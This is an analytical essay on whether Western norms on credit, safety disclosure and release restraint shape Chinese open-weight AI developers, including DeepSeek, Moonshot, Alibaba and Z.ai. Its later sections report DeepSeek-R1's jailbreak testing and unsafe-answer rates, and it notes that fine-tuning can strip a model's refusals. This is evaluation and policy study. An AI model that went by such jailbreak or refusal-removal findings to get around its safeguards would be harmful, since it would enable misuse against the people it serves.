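# Do Western machine-learning norms constrain Chinese and other non-Western open-weight AI developers?

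## Which norms are meant, and how could reputation enforce them?

An open-weight model is an artificial-intelligence model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and they determine how it behaves. Since 2025, Chinese companies have published many of the most capable open-weight models. Researchers and commentators who work in English follow the releases closely, and they praise or criticize the companies for acknowledging or hiding borrowed work, for publishing or skipping safety tests, and for releasing a powerful model openly at all. It is harder to establish whether this changes what the companies do, because they also answer to the Chinese government, to customers and to foreign law.

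The best known of them is DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou. According to *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief, DeepSeek's R1 model led to the chip maker Nvidia's one-day loss on the American stock market, the largest any company had suffered. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models, used by developers around the world. Moonshot AI, another startup, makes the Kimi models. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, reported that Kimi K3 beat every rival in blind tests of front-end coding when it appeared in July 2026. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, makes the GLM series. Baidu, the search company, long kept its models closed before it began publishing the weights of some. Smaller groups elsewhere include the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which makes the Falcon models. These developers have varying reasons for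 openness, including commerce and prestige.

### Why nobody can take a release back

A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor how people use it, filter requests, fix faults and close accounts. It gives up all of this when it publishes the weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that open-weight models come with "no undo button" because people can copy and share the files indefinitely. People can also cheaply remove the model's trained refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new data. Fine-tuning can also weaken the safeguards by accident, and standard tests often miss the damage. Licences offer limited protection. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged Chinese military use of Meta's open models, which Meta's licence expressly forbade.

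DeepSeek's release policy of December 2026 took the same difficulty into account. 刘 (2026) explained in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*) that the company's control over later uses weakens once the weights are out.

### Credit, disclosure and restraint

The credit norm is the expectation that developers acknowledge the models, code and data they build on and respect their licences. In March 2026 Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, launched a coding model called Composer 2. Its announcement did not mention that Cursor had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, VentureBeat reported. A developer known on X as Fynn discovered this within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a proxy and reading the model's identifier in an outgoing request. Cursor confirmed the origin after users pressed it, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer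 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). A Cursor vice-president added that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model.

Moonshot's licence explicitly asks for credit. The blog post *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2* quotes the clause, which requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5". Instead of complaining, Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a message that the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reproduced. It described the arrangement, which ran through the hosting company Fireworks AI, as an "authorized commercial partnership". Cursor may therefore not have breached any contract, but users still objected to its silence about the model. In this case an American company had built on a Chinese model without crediting it. Some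 years earlier, many Chinese labs had built their first models on Llama, from the American company Meta.

The disclosure norm is the expectation that developers test a model for dangers and publish the results at or before release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models in August 2025, is a good example. OpenAI's staff first tested the larger model, unmodified, against the thresholds in the company's safety framework, its written policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does about them. The model fell below the "High" level in biology and chemistry, in cyberattack and in AI self-improvement. To simulate an attacker, staff then fine-tuned private copies to be as dangerous as possible in biology and chemistry and in cyberattack, and tested those. An internal advisory group reviewed the results and concluded that even these copies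 stayed below "High".

The staff also asked whether the release would advance what open models in general can do in biology. They answered no, because on most of the tests at least one existing open model scored close to the doctored copy without tampering. The argument is reasonable, but it has the awkward consequence that the more other developers have already released, the less any further release seems to add.

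The restraint norm is the expectation that developers delay, weaken or withhold a model whose release would be too dangerous. OpenAI's handling of the same models is a mild example. In July 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the launch about a week before the planned date and said that the company needed time for more safety tests. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes him as explaining that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025), he set no new date. His colleague Aidan Clark said that "this one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could not retire the model later.

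The models came out less than four weeks after that, so OpenAI gave up little by holding back. Phillips, in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*, instead took the delay as a sign of how hard OpenAI found it to keep pace with Chinese open models. Both accounts may be true, and Altman's announcement isn't enough to tell them apart.

### Who does the judging

"Western" is a loose label for the people who apply these norms. They meet at English-language conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, put models on Hugging Face and code on GitHub, and argue on X. Many of them are Chinese, including some at American universities and some at the companies under discussion, so a Chinese developer's "Western" critic may well be a former classmate. Moonshot responded to the Cursor affair in English on X, and it uploaded the weights of Kimi K3 to Hugging Face. Özcan and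 colleagues note that GitHub recorded a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America in 2024.

These people also disagree about open release. In a statement published by Fortune (2025), OpenAI argued for open models to spread "democratic AI principles" and closed ones to prevent misuse. A critic in the same article accused the company of "talking out of both sides". The Jamestown Foundation reported that when Moonshot released Kimi K3, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed it.

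*Self-Regulation Meets the Open-Weight Problem*, an essay from the same month, describes two possible outcomes. In the first, Chinese open models stay close behind American ones and make American precautions pointless or even counterproductive. In the second, truly dangerous models have yet to arrive, and China will also hold them back when they do. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, observes that open weights let anyone with enough computing power use a model for cyberattacks, but also give customers a cheaper alternative to OpenAI and Anthropic that they can run themselves.

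Western companies have not set a consistent example either. As of mid-2025, according to Özcan and colleagues, Meta had released its most advanced open models without any public assessment against its own safety framework, and the French company Mistral had published a framework for moderating users' inputs but no further tests of dangerous capabilities. Many people also defend publishing powerful models, whereas almost nobody defends hiding which model a developer has built on.

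### How disapproval could change conduct

Political scientists have long studied how disapproval works where nobody can compel obedience, mostly among states. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". A norm can be recognised by how people react, since they disapprove when an actor breaks it and either praise compliance or, once they take the norm for granted, don't react to it.

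"International Norm Dynamics and Political Change" describes a life cycle in which campaigners first persuade some states to adopt a norm. Past a tipping point, which rarely comes before about a third of states have joined, the rest follow quickly because they want legitimacy, want to fit in, or want others (and themselves) to think well of them. Eventually people stop discussing the norm. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years to reach its first twenty states, by 1930, and about forty-eight more adopted it over the next twenty years.

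It matters which states adopt a norm, as well as how many. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it, as with Britain and France, which both produced land mines, in the campaign to ban those weapons. Their theory is about states, so applying it to companies is an analogy, although they do mention campaigners who lobby companies directly. If the analogy holds, it applies most strongly to norms of restraint. A safety report from one developer is useful even if its competitors publish nothing, but a single open release of a dangerous model defeats everyone else's restraint. Every developer able to build such a model is therefore critical to a norm against releasing it.

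For blame to change what a developer does, four things have to happen:

1. Somebody notices the breach. With Composer 2 this took hours. Anyone can see that a safety report is missing, but a careless report is harder to spot, and outsiders have little means of checking whether a company follows its own framework. Open weights help here, since independent researchers can run their own tests. A model that a developer quietly keeps back leaves nothing to see, so restraint can easily go unrewarded.
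2. Enough people judge it wrong. Finnemore and Sikkink report that clear and specific norms tend to be more effective than vague ones. Moonshot's licence gives the exact words to display and the revenue at which the duty begins. For the danger at which a developer should withhold a model, Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard.
3. The judgement reaches an audience whose approval the developer values: recruits, customers, investors, officials. An angry thread on X does nothing by itself to a company whose audiences never read it.
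4. The loss that the developer expects from those audiences exceeds the cost of complying. A line of acknowledgement costs next to nothing. Danger tests take staff and weeks of work. Withholding a flagship model may cost a company its users and its place in the race.

The third step may also weaken as developers succeed. Finnemore and Sikkink expect the most eager adopters of a norm to be those who feel insecure about their standing, and they cite research that uses this insecurity to explain why Japan was more open than Germany to international norms on refugees. A developer that believes it is behind has more use for foreign approval than one that believes it leads. By the end of 2025, Stanford HAI judged that Chinese models seemed to have caught up with or even surpassed those from the rest of the world.

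Restraint is also harder to enforce because release is permanent. Cursor could name its base model once people had complained, and a developer can publish a missing safety report months late, but released weights cannot be recalled. Blame can therefore prevent a particular dangerous release only if the developer expects to be blamed and withholds the weights.

### What happens to a norm when it travels

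The life cycle model treats a norm as much the same wherever it spreads. In *How Ideas Spread* (2004), the political scientist Amitav Acharya objected that this leaves out the people who receive it. Through what he calls localization, they rework a foreign idea until it fits their existing beliefs and institutions. He modeled this on how Southeast Asian rulers adopted Indian ideas of kingship. They borrowed what strengthened their authority, dropped the rest, and kept their older beliefs about a ruler's innate spiritual power.

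Acharya tested the idea on the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which faced two foreign proposals in the 1990s. One was for a security forum covering the wider Asia-Pacific. It drew on European ideas of common security, and ASEAN adopted a modified version. The other would have loosened the rule against interfering in members' internal affairs, but produced only some weak policy instruments. He attributes the difference to how far local actors could fit each proposal to ASEAN's existing norms and use it to strengthen them.

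He argues that a norm spreads best when it is taken up by credible "insider proponents" whom nobody can dismiss as stooges of outsiders. In his Soviet example, supporters of a less provocative defence posture revived a defensive tradition from Soviet history so that they would not seem to be copying the West. A new norm can also replace a local practice outright, but mainly where people at home already doubt the practice. The campaign against foot-binding in China succeeded because Chinese reformers wanted the change for their own reasons. In 1930s Kenya, a nationalist movement defended female circumcision against the campaign to end it.

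Applied to AI, this suggests that a Chinese developer might adopt danger testing under a Chinese name, cite a domestic rule for it and never mention a foreign critic. An observer who looked only for documents like OpenAI's would miss this influence. But if compliance can take almost any local form, almost any domestic safety measure could be mistaken for a Western norm, so a claim of Western influence needs some evidence that the measure was borrowed.

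### A rule for weighing the audiences

A simple rule makes the fourth step more exact. For each audience, let p be the chance that it reacts to a breach and L the loss to the developer if it does. Let C be the cost of complying. The developer complies when the sum of p × L over all audiences is greater than C:

p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … > C

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that foreign peers react to a breach with probability 0.5 and can inflict a loss of 10. A developer that breaches a norm then expects to lose 0.5 × 10 = 5. Publishing danger tests would mean a loss of only 2, so the threat of disapproval is enough to make the developer publish. Withholding a flagship model would mean a loss of 40, far more than the 10 it would expect to lose even if peers were certain to react, so the threat would not make it withhold the model.

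A regulator at home might also react, with probability 0.9, and inflict a loss of 50. The expected loss from the regulator alone is 0.9 × 50 = 45, which exceeds 40, so the developer withholds the model. Even if peers condemned the release in advance, this decision is not evidence of their influence, because the developer would have withheld the model without them.

| Decision | Cost C | Peers | Regulator | Outcome |
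|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish danger tests | 2 | 5 | 0 | Publishes, because of the peers |
| Withhold the flagship | 40 | 5 | 0 | Releases it |
| Withhold the flagship | 40 | 5 | 45 | Withholds it, with or without the peers |
| Withhold the flagship | 40 | 5 | 37 | Withholds it, and only because the peers add their 5 |

In the last row, the regulator's probability of reacting is slightly lower, at 0.74, and the peers' disapproval changes the developer's decision. With these numbers, it can do so only if everyone else's disapproval weighs more than 35 and no more than 40, which is a narrow range. A developer can also comply partially, by delaying release instead of withholding it. If a month's delay means a loss of 4, the peers can get the developer to delay on their own, although they could never get it to withhold release on their own.

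Disagreement among foreign peers further weakens their influence. Suppose admirers of open release would punish the developer for withholding a model, with probability 0.4 and a loss of 10. That expected loss of 4 would offset most of the expected loss of 5 from critics if the developer released it, leaving a net incentive of 1 towards restraint.

The rule leaves out the influence that audiences have on one another. Foreign criticism may alarm a customer or give a regulator an idea, and its indirect effect is then larger than its direct one. The rule also leaves out people who follow a norm without calculating whether it benefits them. Finnemore and Sikkink stress that professional training teaches people to value certain things above others. An engineer who learned to test for dangers as part of the job may therefore do so even when nobody is watching.

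### How to recognise influence

Finnemore and Sikkink insist on separating the existence of a norm from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The United States kept using land mines in South Korea, but by giving reasons for doing so it showed that it recognised a norm against them. Similarly, an apology or a justification from an AI company is evidence that the company recognises a norm, but a claim that foreign opinion changed its conduct needs further evidence.

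Timing is the easiest thing to check. The change has to come after the criticism, with enough time for the work involved. A developer that publishes a long series of danger tests three days after a scandal had almost certainly begun them earlier. Wording is the next thing to check. A developer may name the complaint or adopt the critics' categories and thresholds, and borrowed terms can reveal a foreign source even where the developer credits a domestic one. But wording is easy to change, so what the developer gave up also matters. Forgoing revenue or delaying a launch is stronger evidence than adding a paragraph to a web page. Persistence matters too, because attention fades. The release after the scandal is often the most informative, since by then commentators have moved on and the company could drop the practice unnoticed.

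Other causes are the hardest thing to rule out when judging whether reputation changed a developer's conduct. A new law, a large customer's demand, an order from officials or a jump in the model's capabilities may each lead a developer to do what foreign critics asked, at about the time they asked. The most informative cases are the ones where these other causes were absent or pushed the opposite way.

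## Whose approval do Chinese developers seek?

Chinese developers have explained several times, mostly in Chinese, why they give their models away. They were mostly addressing people whose help they wanted, such as journalists, engineers and investors. They want foreign respect, but they also depend on their own staff, on rivals who can take their users, on investors and on officials.

### Respect and recruits at DeepSeek

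Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek and financed it through his hedge fund High-Flyer, gave a rare interview to the Chinese outlet Waves in July 2024. DeepSeek had just impressed American researchers with V2, a model that was cheap to run because the company's engineers had redesigned part of the standard architecture. In ChinaTalk's annotated translation, *Deepseek*, Liang says the work was fairly ordinary by American standards and surprised people because a Chinese company was "joining their game as an innovation contributor".

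The interviewer asked how a company could protect itself while giving its inventions away. Liang replied that DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing and that engineers feel a sense of accomplishment when others follow their work. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said that it earns the company respect. He said that DeepSeek's team protected it, because the team kept learning. He also said that DeepSeek would not follow OpenAI and Mistral in switching from open to closed models.

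He also seems to have felt a debt. He said Chinese firms had relied for thirty years on technology that Western-led communities had built, and that China should now contribute instead of freeriding. This is close to the credit norm because it concerns what people owe to those whose work they use, and it has little to do with danger. ChinaTalk's editors noted that DeepSeek's mission statement did not mention safety and gave curiosity as the reason for unravelling artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human breadth of ability.

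Foreign respect may matter to Liang partly because it helps him hire at home. Nobody on the V2 team had returned from overseas. Most were recent graduates or doctoral students from leading universities, and Liang argued that China underrated such people because it did so little original research. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek paid them about as much as ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, would. Royle (2026), in *Despite China’s 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don’t*, adds that staff have no performance targets and do no overtime. If the pay is similar elsewhere, the freedom to do research that is read across the field is a good reason to choose DeepSeek.

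By 2026 Liang also had investors to persuade. He met them online for four hours, on May 20 according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence*, and a supposed transcript later circulated in China. Liang has not confirmed it, according to The Low Down, a newsletter on Asia's digital economy that translated parts of it. In the Chinese text he calls keeping the team together the company's one essential interest, and recalls that employees cheered in the company chat when he cut a model's price to a quarter. If the transcript is accurate, DeepSeek's engineers can hurt the company more by leaving than any foreign critic can, and many of them want their models to be cheap and widely used.

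Liang also gave the investors a commercial case for openness. DeepSeek prices its hosted service so that a server pays for itself in ten months, which means it would bring in about six times its cost over five years. Other firms can download the weights and sell the same service, but he doubts that they can run the models as cheaply, so they would make no money at DeepSeek's price. A developer that charged a hundred times its costs could lose its customers to a rival that hosted the same open model and charged twenty times its costs. On this argument, a company can release its models openly and still make money if it accepts a limited margin and runs them more efficiently than anyone else.

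This is compatible with what he told Waves, although he now emphasized revenue rather than respect. Both conversations were in Chinese, so the change had more to do with the audience than with the language.

### Moonshot wanted a reputation

Shortly after Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, one of its developers published a post about the model in Chinese on a personal site. *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) quotes a ChatGPT translation of the post. The first reason the developer gives for opening the model is reputation. The developer argues that K2 would have received far less attention as a closed service, and might have drawn the kind of criticism that xAI's Grok 4 received despite performing well. *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market* (Chen) likewise describes the company as seeking fresh attention in the global market while trying to keep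 an edge over DeepSeek.

The developer had practical reasons too. Within a day of the release, volunteers had adapted K2 to run on Apple's MLX software and compressed it to take up less memory, work that Moonshot had too few people to do itself. Openness also forced the company to build a better model, because a published model has to work by itself on other people's computers. A company that offers only a closed chatbot can hide dozens of models and hand-written workflows behind it and let users believe they are talking to one system.

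Moonshot's public statements in English have been more commercial, as in its message to Cursor. Its rule that the largest users must display Kimi's name may be the clearest evidence of what it wants from foreigners, since Moonshot asks them for recognition instead of payment. With Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot added a clause, quoted by Willison, that requires companies selling access to hosted models to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use if their group's revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months.

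### Alibaba's cloud and Z.ai's customers

In a December 2025 brief with the DigiChina project, Stanford HAI found that researchers at Chinese labs see open release as an important way to gain credibility in the global AI community. Many of them also think that a lively open-source community needs wide access to models. Their employers have other motives, which vary with what each company sells.

| Developer | Owners and investors | How open weights can bring in money | Licence of its main 2025 model |
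|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Stock-market shareholders | Users may buy computing from Alibaba's cloud | Apache 2.0, highly permissive |
| DeepSeek | High-Flyer; since 2026 also Tencent and others | Sells access to its hosted models and installs them for public bodies | MIT, the most permissive |
| Moonshot | Alibaba and Tencent, among others | Sells access; since K3, large hosting firms need an agreement with it | MIT, plus a duty on large users to display the name |
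| Z.ai | Alibaba, Tencent and state entities; spun out of Tsinghua University | Supplies clients who use various cloud providers | MIT |

Alibaba is China's leading cloud provider, and it can give Qwen away because companies that use the model may rent Alibaba's computers to run it. It markets Qwen to businesses as an "AI operating system" and names HP and AstraZeneca as clients. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the base for its flagship model, and Stanford HAI suggested that this might also bring Alibaba's cloud business customers from across Southeast Asia. Alibaba can lose some standing among researchers and still gain if companies keep renting its computers. This also makes it easier for Alibaba to decide, model by model, whether openness is profitable.

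A start-up has fewer ways to earn from a free model. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud business, so they run their models on other companies' computers or install them on the customer's premises. They rely heavily on their reputation to attract customers, more than Alibaba does, though a Chinese ministry or hospital may care mainly about a reputation for reliability and price.

Chinese rivals are also an audience, and they can retaliate quickly. When DeepSeek cut its prices in May 2024, Z.ai followed within five days, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent later did the same. Licences loosened in a similar way. In 2024 Alibaba restricted its largest Qwen 2.5 model to research, but it later released the more capable Qwen3 on terms that allow almost any use. Baidu's chief executive was one of China's strongest advocates of closed models until the company opened its Ernie 4.5 models in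 June 2025. Stanford HAI attributes part of this shift to competitive pressure, since a developer that withholds its weights risks losing users to one that releases them.

### How many people use the models

The strategy has worked for developers seeking recognition. In September 2025, Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of all downloads there and American developers for 15.8%. Among new models published on the site in September 2025 that were adapted from an existing model, 63% were based on a Chinese one.

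Stanford HAI cautions that adoption is hard to measure, because nobody has a full record of who runs a model after downloading it. The two download shares are also close. The figure for derivatives is better evidence of adoption, since a person who adapts a model has at least done some work with it.

The models also did well on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. On December 4, 2025, 22 releases from five Chinese labs ranked above OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the best American open model. Developers can game such rankings, so the exact positions mean little.

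By July 2026 foreign companies were competing to sell a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) noted that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and that its weights fill 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face, so hardly anyone can run it at home. But seven providers already offered it through the marketplace OpenRouter when he wrote, most of them at Moonshot's own price. *Kimi K3*, in the American open-models newsletter Interconnects, ranked Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.2 above the models it listed for Meta and Google DeepMind. It also treated K3 as a sign that China had recommitted to open release.

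### Scarce chips

American export controls, which began in October 2022, make openness more attractive. Developers need advanced chips both to train a model and to answer users' requests. In 2024 Liang said that the ban on chip shipments was DeepSeek's problem and that money never had been. He estimated that China's best labs needed four times as much computing power as the world leaders for the same result, because weaker model designs and training doubled the requirement and less efficient use of data doubled it again.

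Chinese labs responded partly with designs that use less computing. Many of their models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the parameters are used for any given piece of text. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion at a time, about 3%. Open release also saves chips. When an outside company hosts K3, it supplies the chips, and Moonshot gains a user it might not have had the capacity to serve. Huawei has marketed DeepSeek's models through its cloud in South Africa and elsewhere in the region, so DeepSeek can reach customers there without building anything.

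A shortage of chips doesn't fully explain why Chinese developers publish weights. Alibaba has a large cloud business and publishes weights anyway, while ByteDance, which faces the same export controls, has kept its leading models closed. The shortage probably matters most to a start-up with a popular model and too few computers to serve it.

If criticism leads hosting companies to drop a model, a developer that relies on their computers loses distribution as well as esteem. The companies could also demand safety tests before agreeing to sell the model. However, seven of them were offering K3 almost immediately.

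### Investors and officials

Alibaba and Tencent have invested in both Moonshot and Z.ai, so two of the start-ups' largest competitors can also refuse them money. DeepSeek had no outside investors until 2026, when it raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in its first funding round, according to a Chinese report translated by Sinocism (2026). Liang, its founder, contributed 20 billion yuan, Tencent 10 billion and a national AI investment fund 1 billion. Because Liang supplied about two-fifths of the money, the other investors should find it difficult to overrule him.

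The investors' questions give some idea of what they reward. The Low Down translated thirteen exchanges from the meeting. Investors asked about computing power, data, products, profits and the road to AGI, and none asked about misuse or dangerous capabilities. The newsletter chose which exchanges to translate, so it may have left out questions about those risks, but they can't have dominated the meeting. When an investor asked how Liang would reconcile pure research with the stock market, he replied that selling access to models could support a listed company even if progress stopped.

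He also told them that the government would not give him "a single cent". The state fund's 1 billion yuan is an investment, so the remark may be literally true, but officials have other ways to help or harm him. At least 72 local government agencies had built DeepSeek's models into their systems by March 2025, according to a report that Stanford HAI cites. Beijing promotes open source, and Xi Jinping praised it at a Shanghai conference in 2026, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. But Beijing also began a crackdown on technology platforms in late 2020, and some DeepSeek executives reportedly could no longer travel freely, a restriction that foreign reviewers have no power to impose.

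Foreign esteem may still help a company with its own government. Premier Li Qiang invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a symposium in January 2025, after V3 had attracted wide attention among AI researchers. Until then, DeepSeek had received little or no direct state support. Fidelity's news report *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* describes television pictures of him among grey-haired academics, officials and executives from state-owned companies. The order of events suggests that success abroad raised his standing at home, though officials may simply have noticed a strong model. If officials do treat foreign praise as a sign of quality, foreign critics also have indirect influence, provided officials find their criticism persuasive.

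### Does wanting attention mean fearing blame?

Seeking foreign researchers' approval would push a company to test its models and hold back dangerous ones only if those researchers' approval depended on it. Interconnects' *Kimi K2 and when "DeepSeek Moments" become normal* appeared the week after K2's launch and praised a permissively licensed model that could compete with the American frontier. Moonshot's technical report, which included a section on safety evaluations, came out about two and a half weeks after the launch, so at least this praise came before foreigners could read the safety results.

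The four companies' reports on their main 2025 models allow a rough comparison. Moonshot's had a safety section, and DeepSeek followed its original R1 report with a peer-reviewed version that included twelve pages on safety. Stanford HAI describes detailed benchmark results in the reports on Alibaba's Qwen3 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 but mentions no safety evaluations. Yet Qwen became the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, and in December 2025 Z.ai's next model, GLM-4.6, tied with one of Moonshot's for first place among open models on Chatbot Arena. Four developers are too few to prove anything, and Qwen gains downloads by coming in many sizes, but publishing less about safety doesn't seem to have noticeably hurt Alibaba or Z.ai.

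When foreign experts do ask for evidence, they often want to know whether the model is as good as the developer claims. A guest on an IBM podcast, discussing Moonshot's later K2 Thinking, wanted an independent assessment of its outstanding performance. Such a request can make a developer more honest about benchmarks without leading it to test whether its model could help with biological weapons.

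Suppose w is how much a developer values foreign esteem, and t is how much esteem it gains by publishing danger tests. Its incentive to publish them is then w × t. If t is close to zero, the developer may care a great deal about foreign opinion and still have little reason to test. With the invented values w = 10 and t = 0.1, the incentive is 1, which would not outweigh a burden of 2.

If admirers of openness outnumber cautious observers, a developer that cares more about foreign opinion has a stronger reason to release its model. Let w be the weight that a developer gives to foreign opinion, r the esteem that it gains from cautious observers by withholding the weights, and o the esteem that it loses among people who wanted them. Its incentive to withhold is then w × (r − o). If r = 1 and o = 3, the incentive is −20 for a developer with w = 10 and −40 for one with w = 20. The Moonshot developer's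 post fits this case, because the criticism that he or she feared was a reason to open K2.

The numbers could change, because foreign companies that build products on these models may start asking for test results. They have more to lose from a dangerous fault than hobbyists do. Engineers who want their peers' respect would also have more reason to test if those peers started to value testing.

For now, the audience abroad is quicker to object when a company overstates its openness. Moonshot called K2's licence a modified MIT licence, and some commentators complained that its attribution clause violated the spirit of open source. K3's licence was more restrictive, but Moonshot no longer called it a modified MIT licence and consistently wrote "open weight" instead of "open source". Willison gave the company credit for the change. Moonshot may have been listening to the critics, or its lawyers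 may have preferred the accurate term.

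## What can journals and conferences demand of Chinese researchers?

Foreign admirers of Chinese models have rarely made their praise conditional on safety tests. Journal editors and conference organisers can require such tests, because they can refuse to publish a paper until its authors have answered the peer reviewers. This gives them power only over researchers who want to publish with them. DeepSeek wanted a paper in *Nature*, and in 2025 it published far more about the safety of its R1 model than it had when it released the weights. In March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, announced that they would turn some researchers away because of where they worked. Chinese scientific bodies called for a boycott, and the organisers backed down within four days.

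### DeepSeek submits R1 to *Nature*

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and posted a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on January 22, before peer review. *Nature* published the reviewed version on September 17, almost eight months later. By then people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Elizabeth Gibney, the *Nature* reporter who wrote the article, described R1 as probably the first major language model to go through peer review.

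The reviewers therefore had no say over the release. If they had rejected the paper, the weights would have stayed online, and DeepSeek would have lost only a prestigious publication.

Gibney reports that DeepSeek's team responded to the reviewers by toning down language that made the model sound human and by clarifying technical details, including the kinds of training data it had used and the model's safety. One of the reviewers, Lewis Tunstall, a machine-learning engineer at Hugging Face, called the review "a very welcome precedent". He argued that outsiders can hardly judge whether such systems pose risks unless developers share much of this information. His argument for disclosure applies equally to a model that is already public.

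Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) are fairly candid about R1's risks in their published paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They acknowledge that R1 is open to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. A jailbreak could, for example, get R1 to produce a plan for making explosives, and the model's stronger reasoning would make the plan more workable. They also mention the risk from fine-tuning. They rate R1's safety on its own as "moderate", comparable to that of the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and as superior once DeepSeek adds an external filter.

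### What the safety tests measured

The DeepSeek-AI Team reported the results in the paper's supplement, which first describes the filter. Software on DeepSeek's own service checks each query against a list of keywords. If there is a match, it sends the conversation to another model, DeepSeek-V3, with a prompt that sets out eleven safety standards. The service withdraws the answer if V3 classifies it as a violation. DeepSeek's team published the whole prompt and recommended that other companies build a similar system. People who download R1 get no filter unless they add one.

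The team then compared R1 with other models on six public benchmarks, sets of test questions written by other researchers. The questions cover topics such as self-harm, social bias and illegal activity. R1 averaged 95.0% with the filter, slightly above Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 94.6%, and 85.9% without it. The whole difference between R1's two averages comes from HarmBench, where R1 scored 89.3% with the filter and 35.0% without. GPT-4o scored 72.7% on the same benchmark. The team attributes R1's weak result to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for song lyrics that R1 should have refused. That would make the score less alarming, but the team did not break it down by type of question.

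For more detail, the team wrote its own test, with 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 topics. It then translated them into English, which brought the total to 1,120. A later version of GPT-4o classified each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and people who checked a sample agreed with it more than 95% of the time. To simulate attackers, the team collected 2,232 jailbreak templates, attached them to the questions at random and ran the test again.

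| Model | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks | Refusals, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, no filter | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, no filter | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
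| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |

These figures support the comparison with GPT-4o only for plain questions. Under jailbreaks, the downloadable version of R1 gave unsafe answers almost three times as often. The filter cut the rate to 4.3%, mostly by refusing nearly everything.

The team says open models suffer more from jailbreaks because people run them without a filter, but that can't fully explain the results. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 is also open-weight, and it did about as well as GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3 started from the same base model as R1 and gave unsafe answers less than half as often. DeepSeek's reasoning training probably made R1 more vulnerable. The team also writes that R1 handles questions about crime exceptionally well, which is true only with the filter. Without it, 28.9% of R1's answers on illegal activity were unsafe, the highest rate of any model in the comparison.

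Another test had 9,330 questions in 50 languages. R1 scored 74.2% without the filter and 85.9% with it, compared with 88.3% for Claude. The team gave five points for a safe answer and four for a refusal, so a filter that refuses often could still score well.

All these tests measure whether R1 will answer a harmful question. They don't measure how much its answers would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network. OpenAI had tried to measure this with its modified copies of gpt-oss a month before the *Nature* paper appeared. DeepSeek's team reported no similar test.

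The tests also combine foreign and Chinese elements. Several benchmarks came from American researchers, and an American model did the grading. But the filter's standards require answers to follow local policies and forbid instructions for bypassing network restrictions. The team's 28 topics also include "Threats to National Security" and "Cults and Superstition". This resembles what Acharya called localization, because DeepSeek used a format that foreign reviewers would recognise and filled part of it with Chinese regulators' concerns.

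### Where the training data came from

A model can do well on a test because its training data contained the answers, which researchers call contamination. DeepSeek's team describes deleting any training text that shared ten consecutive words with a test question or solution. This removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. The team concedes that the method misses paraphrases, so benchmarks from before 2024 may still be contaminated. As a further check, it tested R1 on problems from a 2025 American mathematics competition that were published after R1 was trained. R1 solved 75% of them and OpenAI's o1 solved 80%, which is good evidence that R1 wasn't just remembering answers.
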